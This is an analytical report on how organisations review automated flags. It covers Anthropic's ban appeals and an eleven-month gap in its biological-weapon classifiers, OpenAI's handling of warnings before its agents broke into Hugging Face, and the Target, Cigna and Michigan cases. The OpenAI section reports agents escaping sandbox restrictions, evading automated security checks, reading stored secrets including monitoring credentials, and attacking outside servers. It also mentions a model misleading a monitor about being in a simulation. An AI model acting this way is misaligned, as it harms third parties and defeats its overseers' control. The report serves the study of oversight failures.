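Neither percentage for 2026 is the false-positive rate, the share of legitimate accounts that Anthropic wrongly bans. The figures don't include the number of legitimate accounts or the number of wrongful bans, which are both needed to calculate that rate.

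The 10.6% covers only people who appealed, who are not a random sample of banned users. Someone who opened thousands of accounts to send spam probably won't contest each ban, while a person who lost a year of work has a strong reason to. That would make 10.6% too high as an estimate for all bans. The 0.4% is likely to be too low, because it counts every ban that nobody appealed as correct. Some innocent users will have given up, switched to another chatbot or never found the form.

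If every overturned ban was a mistake, Anthropic wrongly banned at least 42,000 accounts. If mistakes were as common among all banned accounts as among those whose owners appealed, the total would be about 1.2 million. Neither figure is a firm limit, because reviewers can wrongly reject an appeal or restore an account out of leniency, and some of the appeals may concern bans from the previous half-year.

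A random audit would narrow the range considerably. Suppose qualified reviewers re-examined 1,000 bans chosen at random and found 20 mistakes. The company could estimate with 95% confidence that between about 1.2% and 3.1% of its bans were wrong (140,000 to 350,000 accounts). At 5 minutes per account, the audit would take 83 hours, although some accounts would surely need longer.

Compared with the previous half-year, bans and appeals both rose roughly eightfold, but overturned bans rose 25-fold, and it is unclear why. Anthropic's detectors may have become less accurate, or its appeals process more generous. The mix of bans may also have changed. In August 2025 Anthropic described bans as enforcement of its usage policy, and in its next update it also mentioned breaches of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. But it was already using that broader description before the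 jump in 2026, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The figures also don't show who decides appeals. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* tells banned users that the Safeguards team "can further investigate" why it disabled the account, but does not promise that a person will read every appeal. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says in its overview that Claude models detect violations, but does not specify who handles the appeals.

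The number of appeals doesn't show whether people read them all either. At 5 minutes each, 398,000 appeals would take about 33,000 hours, or roughly 30 people reading 6 hours a day, every day for the half-year. Anthropic could afford that. It could also have software reject the weakest appeals and give people the rest, and the published totals would look the same. This matters to a user whom a classifier has wrongly flagged, because a related model may well get the appeal wrong too.

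The EU's Digital Services Act goes further than Anthropic's own wording by requiring online platforms to have qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints, and forbidding them to rely on automation alone. But Anthropic considers only some features of Claude.ai to fall under the Act, so these rules may cover only a small part of the 398,000 appeals.

### The father whose Google account stayed closed

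An appeal can fail even when the evidence is unusually strong. In August 2022 the New York Times reported on a San Francisco father it called Mark. In February 2021 a nurse had asked him for pictures of his toddler's swollen genitals before a video consultation, and he took them with his phone. The doctor prescribed antibiotics. The phone had copied the photographs to Google's servers, and two days later Google disabled Mark's account for suspected child abuse material.

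Mark lost his email, contacts and years of family photographs. He also lost his phone number, because Google provided his mobile service. He explained the medical reason, but Google rejected his appeal. The company had also reported him, and the San Francisco police obtained the contents of his account. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred, but had trouble telling him because his number and email address no longer worked.

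Mark asked whether the investigator could tell Google that he was innocent, and learned that he would have to do it himself. He sent Google the police report, but it kept his account closed. Google told the newspaper that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the pictures, and that they had also found a troubling video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark thought the video probably showed a private moment with his wife and son.

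An image can break a company's rules without being criminal, so Google could fairly argue that the police's conclusion did not settle whether the photographs broke its rules. But a Google reviewer could have checked the medical explanation by asking the clinic, with Mark's consent, whether it had requested the photographs. Google gave too little weight to the evidence the police had, and the police had no power over the account.

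Google could also have lifted only part of the block, letting Mark retrieve his contacts and ordinary email while it kept the disputed images blocked. Anthropic now does something similar by letting banned users log in to export their data or delete their accounts. It may restrict the export depending on the violation, though, so a parent in Mark's position might still get little back.

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires platforms to give reasons for closing an account and lets users take a dispute to a certified outside body as well as to court. The platform must engage with that body but does not have to accept its decision. The Act does not cover users in the United States.

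AI companies now also use the kind of detection that caught Mark. Most of Anthropic's reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children come from hash matching, which compares an uploaded image with known abuse images and would be very unlikely to flag a new photograph taken for a doctor. But 2,018 of the 15,079 reports Anthropic made in the first half of 2026 came from a classifier designed to detect abuse images that nobody has catalogued. At about 11 reports a day, a trained person could examine each one and consider a medical explanation before the company permanently closes the account.

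## Cases where the human check failed or was skipped

Google's reviewers looked at Mark's photographs before they kept his account closed. People at OpenAI also reviewed the Tumbler Ridge account, and the dispute is over what they decided. In other cases, nobody saw the flag, people saw it but left the system running, or they decided too fast to have read anything. The remedy depends on the failure, since hiring more reviewers doesn't help if the software never shows anyone the flag.

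### Anthropic's missing flags

In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, that protection did not work on the platforms where contractors hired through outside vendors talk to the models and rate their answers. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

The cause was a setting intended for internal use. It switched off the blocking, and Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* explains that it also switched off the logging of alerts. Either mistake alone would have been much less serious, because staff could have found the problem from logged flags, or contractors would have complained about being blocked. With both off, Anthropic's reviewers had nothing to review, and nobody using the platforms had a reason to report a fault.

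The people who should have acted were whoever owned the setting and whoever was responsible for checking that the classifiers worked on each platform. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not cover the feedback platforms as a source of risk, which may be why nobody checked.

It was not obviously safe to leave contractors out. Vendors vetted them, and many vendors could not have stopped even a low-level malicious actor, in Clubic's paraphrase. Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 such a person could probably have been hired, for example as a red-teamer, someone paid to try to make the model misbehave.

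After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 go through everything the contractors and other users of the platforms had written in that period, looking for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
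| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 conversations they read, although a handful could have served both good and harmful ends. At 5 minutes each, reading them would have taken less than 8 hours.

The result is reassuring about the 62 but less so about the red-teaming transcripts, where an attacker could have hidden most easily because the job was to ask for dangerous information. If the 30 came from the flagged 378 and none was concerning, up to 34 of the 378 could still have been concerning (at 95% confidence). Reading the other 348 would have taken about 29 hours, which seems like little work after an eleven-month gap. The review would also have missed any harmful requests that Sonnet 5 failed to flag, and neither The Next Web nor Clubic reports how many it misses.

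Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short, which fits the idea that an attacker needs help over many steps. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August disclosures, thezvi (2026) agrees that long interactions are more dangerous but points out that a single conversation could be enough for someone stuck on only one or two problems. The shortness of the conversations is therefore weaker evidence than the staff's reading of them.

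The company also raised its February assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low". It wrote that the discovery suggests "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". thezvi thinks this is the right thing to worry about, and guesses that someone who claimed to have got past the classifiers quite possibly went around them, without needing a clever prompt.

Anthropic could have caught this early with an alarm for suspiciously low flag counts, which needs no reviewer and no access to anyone's conversations. Sonnet 5's 1,197 flags over eleven months come to more than 100 a month. The original classifiers would have flagged a different number, but a platform full of people deliberately asking for dangerous information should not produce zero flags for a month, let alone eleven. The red-teamers were in effect running seeded tests every week, but nobody collected the results.

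A second incident on the same platforms went very differently once it was discovered. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to find that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. The access had been open for several weeks, and for about two of those it included Mythos Preview without the biological blocking. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it.

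### OpenAI's warnings before and after Hugging Face

OpenAI had several signals before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and people looked at most of them. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August that gives the dates:

| Date | Signal | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July incident |
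| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a cybersecurity evaluation | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | A shared internal service failed, and monitoring raised an alert | Staff opened an incident, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | None | Staff restarted the cybersecurity evaluations |
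| 11–13 July | No alert told staff about the break-in | None |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed that someone had broken in | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool raised another alert | Staff investigated and began stopping evaluations |
| 20 July | Investigators found evidence linking OpenAI's agents to the break-in | OpenAI told Hugging Face and started containing the agents |

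OpenAI disclosed its involvement publicly on 21 July. By then the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The 27 June alert is the clearest missed chance, because it came two weeks before the break-in. Responders investigated it and correctly identified where the activity came from, but judged that it was not serious enough to justify stopping anything.

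That judgement may have been easier to reach because the evaluation tested whether models could hack software. An alert about apparent hacking could seem to confirm that the test was working. If that was the reasoning, it resembles the mistake Anthropic's monitor made when it accepted Claude Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation. A reviewer who expects bad behaviour needs to know exactly what behaviour is permitted, and on-call security staff may not have known what the evaluation's designers intended.

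OpenAI's later 30-minute rule might have led responders to pause the evaluation on 27 June, because they had traced the alert to real agent activity and it would have been hard to call it a false positive. However, the rule covers only the most severe alerts, so it would have applied only if a person or system had rated this one that severe.

### Who knew what on 5 July

One OpenAI team saw unauthorised communication between agents in May, and the responders to the June alert also came across it. But *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's summary of its investigation, says that the communication and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for the 5 July response.

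This made the July response look more complete than it was. Staff found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of the shared service, and they acted within hours. They closed the route the agents had used, rebuilt the service and told its developer about the vulnerability. That would have been a good response to an ordinary security fault, but staff had treated the agents as a source of damage to one service, when the agents were also looking for ways around their restrictions in general. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, within about a day of the restart, agents reached the internet again by another route.

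The restart was a release decision, like lifting a hold on an account. Staff had evidence that they had repaired the service, but no evidence that the agents would stay inside the evaluation. Someone who knew about the events of May might have asked for some. After the break-in, OpenAI was stricter and did not automatically allow even lower-risk cybersecurity evaluations to resume.

Stopping the evaluation on 27 June might also not have been enough. If staff had stopped one run, fixed one fault and restarted a few days later, they would have done roughly what they did in July. A stop would have helped mainly by giving someone time to connect the June alert with the May observation.

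### How OpenAI replied

OpenAI concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, overstates this admission, since an earlier response might still have failed. OpenAI's wording is fair but incomplete, because little hindsight was needed to recognize the late May signal. Agents were reaching the internet from places where OpenAI had forbidden it, and the team that saw this knew it was not allowed.

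The alerts also failed during the attack itself. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stresses that OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until about a week later, and that its monitoring never alerted the researchers running the evaluation. Those researchers were probably the best people to ask, because they knew what the agents were supposed to be doing.

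According to The Next Web, the independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the agents evaded automated security checks but put less effort into avoiding humans. A person reading the agents' activity might well have noticed what they were doing. This is one of the better arguments for having people review such activity as it happens, although 1,200 agents produced over 70,000 messages in the period studied, so someone would have had to choose which ones to read.

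OpenAI began stopping the evaluations soon after the 19 July alert, but the full shutdown took much longer. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of internal models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. On 29 July staff found and shut down one more version of that model. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Delay therefore also put the monitoring at risk, because an attacker with such credentials might be able to silence the next alert.

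OpenAI is writing a protocol that defines which kinds of agent behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part in the response, who may pause an activity and who may approve restarting it. If it works as described, staff would have to report an observation like the one in May to people outside their team, and a restart like the one on 7 July would need an identified person's approval. The company is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if the people it pages don't respond. That would help with a missed page, but not with a case like the one on 27 June, when people responded and chose to carry on.

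### Target's alarms

Target, the American retailer, had a similar failure in 2013, but its security software could have stopped the attack without anyone's permission.

Attackers got into Target's network in November 2013 and put malicious software on its tills to copy customers' card details. *Missed Alarms and 40 Million Stolen Credit Card Numbers* (Riley, Elgin and colleagues, Bloomberg Businessweek, 2014) reports that a FireEye detection system, which Target had recently installed, raised an alert about the attackers' software on 30 November. Monitoring staff in Bangalore saw the alert and notified the security team in Minneapolis, which did not act on it. More alerts followed on 2 December, when the attackers started moving the stolen data out of the network.

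FireEye's system could delete malicious software automatically, but two anonymous sources who had audited its performance told Bloomberg Businessweek that Target's security team had turned that option off. That would not have been unusual, because many security teams want to make the final decision themselves.

They have good reasons. A false alarm that deleted legitimate software from the tills on the weekend after Thanksgiving could have closed hundreds of shops at the busiest time of year, so C, the cost of delaying something legitimate, would have been enormous. Target's team had probably not used the system long enough to know how often it was wrong.

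Automatic deletion was off at Target, so the attackers' software kept running while nobody decided whether to remove it. The US Justice Department told Target about suspicious activity on 12 December, and Target removed most of the malicious software on 15 December, 15 days after the first alert. The attackers took details of about 40 million payment cards and personal information about up to 70 million people.

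A team that turns off automatic blocking takes on the responsibility of answering alerts quickly, and it should be able to show that it can do so at night and over a holiday weekend. Target could also have chosen a middle option, such as having the software block outgoing transfers from the affected machines while leaving the tills working, or delete the malware automatically if nobody had answered within an hour. Even a 24-hour limit would have expired on 1 December, before the attackers started to transfer the stolen data out.

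Target replied that its team had evaluated the activity and concluded that it did not warrant immediate follow-up. The company was investigating "with the benefit of hindsight" whether a different judgement would have changed the outcome. OpenAI used the same phrase twelve years later. A staff report for the US Senate's commerce committee, *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), found that Target appeared to have missed several opportunities to stop the attack. In 2017 the company paid $18.5 million to settle with 47 states and the District of Columbia. It put its total costs at $292 million before insurance.

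### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

At Target, nobody made the decision in time. Doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, reportedly spent almost no time on their decisions.

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) describes a system called PxDx, which compares the test or procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis and flags the claim if the pair isn't on Cigna's list of acceptable matches. A company doctor then has to sign the denial. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

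Cigna's doctors spent a total of 100 hours on 300,000 claims, an average of 1.2 seconds each. At 5 minutes each, the same claims would have taken 25,000 hours. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that signing 50 denials took about 10 seconds, because doctors could submit them in batches without opening the patients' files.

The average of 1.2 seconds is too short to read even a brief medical record, so the doctors can't have added medical judgement to most of the denials, and their signatures were no safeguard against the software's errors. The average does not show how many of the denials were wrong. If the list of acceptable pairs was good, most of them could have been correct under the patients' insurance plans.

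Having less time made US patent examiners grant more applications, whereas at Cigna less time was associated with denials. Both results fit the idea that hurried reviewers choose whichever decision takes less work. A Cigna doctor could refuse payment with a click, while paying a flagged claim would presumably have meant looking into it.

Appeals offered little protection. According to ProPublica, Cigna had estimated that only about 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial, so a low appeal rate was not evidence that its denials were right.

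Cigna disputed the reporting, saying that PxDx speeds up payment for routine, low-cost procedures, uses simple sorting technology rather than AI, and reviews claims after treatment, so nobody is refused care. The last point is true of the treatment already given, but a patient who gets an unexpected bill may avoid the next test. Whether the system counts as AI matters little here, because a doctor can approve output without reading it just as easily whether it comes from a simple rule or a language model.

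In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, filed in California in July 2023, patients argue that their insurance plans promised that a doctor would decide medical necessity, and that signing a batch of denials does not count. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed parts of the case and allowed others to proceed. The ruling did not decide whether the denials were lawful, because at that stage the judge had to assume that the patients' factual claims were true.

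A company that reviews flagged requests could easily produce similar figures without intending to. If it lets reviewers uphold 50 blocks with one click, some will do so when the queue is long. The software can record how long each item was open and reject decisions on items nobody has opened. That would have prevented most of what ProPublica described, though it wouldn't ensure careful reading.

### Michigan's fraud findings

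Michigan took people out of many decisions. In October 2013 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for fraud in unemployment claims. If a claimant's information differed from an employer's, MiDAS could treat this as a sign of fraud, although claimants and employers often make honest mistakes.

The system sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person had stopped checking after finding work. If no answer arrived within about ten days, the system could find the claimant guilty of fraud without any employee reviewing the case. The state could demand repayment of the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times their value, and collect the money from wages and tax refunds. A person wrongly accused of taking $3,000 could owe $15,000 before interest.

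The state stopped making fully automated findings in 2015 and later reviewed the old ones. An initial review covered 22,427 of them and found that 93% were wrong. Charette (2018), in IEEE Spectrum's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, gives the figures from the completed review:

| How the agency made the finding | Findings | Wrong | Approximate number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,000 |
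| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 10,000 |

The 93% is the figure that people usually quote, but the 85% covers more cases and is probably the better one.

Findings with some human involvement, shown in the second row, were wrong about half as often, but 44% is still a terrible error rate for fraud accusations. We can't conclude that human review halved the errors, because the cases that reached people may have been different from the start. The remaining errors may have occurred because employees deferred to the software (automation bias) or had no better evidence than it did. If a claimant had never seen the questionnaire, for example, a person looking at the file would have found the same missing answer. Reviewers would have helped much more if they had been required to phone the claimant before deciding.

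Appeals came too late for many people, since some learned of the accusation only when the state took their wages or tax refund. By 2017 the agency had agreed to refund about $21 million. In July 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that claimants could also seek compensation from the state for violating their right to due process. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October, more than seven years after it had stopped the automated findings.

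Michigan's experience is a strong argument against letting software make a serious accusation final without human review. It is weaker evidence about brief automated holds, because a delayed chatbot answer harms the user far less than a fraud finding, and the user notices the delay immediately.

### When users give up on the check

People sometimes turn off a check they are supposed to perform, as users of coding agents do when approval prompts interrupt them too often. Others give in after repeated requests. In September 2022, an attacker repeatedly sent login requests to an Uber contractor, who eventually accepted one.

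### The main cases side by side

| Case | What the software flagged | Who should have acted | What happened | The organisation's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 to April 2026 | Nothing that anyone could see | The owners of the setting and of the classifiers | About 133 million exchanges without working biological filters | Real-world harm is very unlikely, but similar unknown gaps are more likely than it had thought |
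| OpenAI, May to July 2026 | Unauthorised agent activity, including an alert two weeks before the break-in | On-call staff and the leaders of the incident response | Agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, and OpenAI learned of it about a week later | Some early signals could have led to an earlier response |
| Target, November to December 2013 | Malicious software | The security team in Minneapolis | Attackers stole details of about 40 million cards | The team judged that the activity did not need immediate follow-up |
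| Cigna, 2022 | Claims whose procedure and diagnosis did not match | The company's doctors | More than 300,000 denials at an average of 1.2 seconds | The system speeds up payment, and the review follows treatment |
| Michigan, 2013 to 2015 | Differences between claimants' and employers' information | Agency employees, whom the process left out | About 34,000 wrong fraud findings by software alone | It ended fully automated findings, paid refunds and settled for $20 million |
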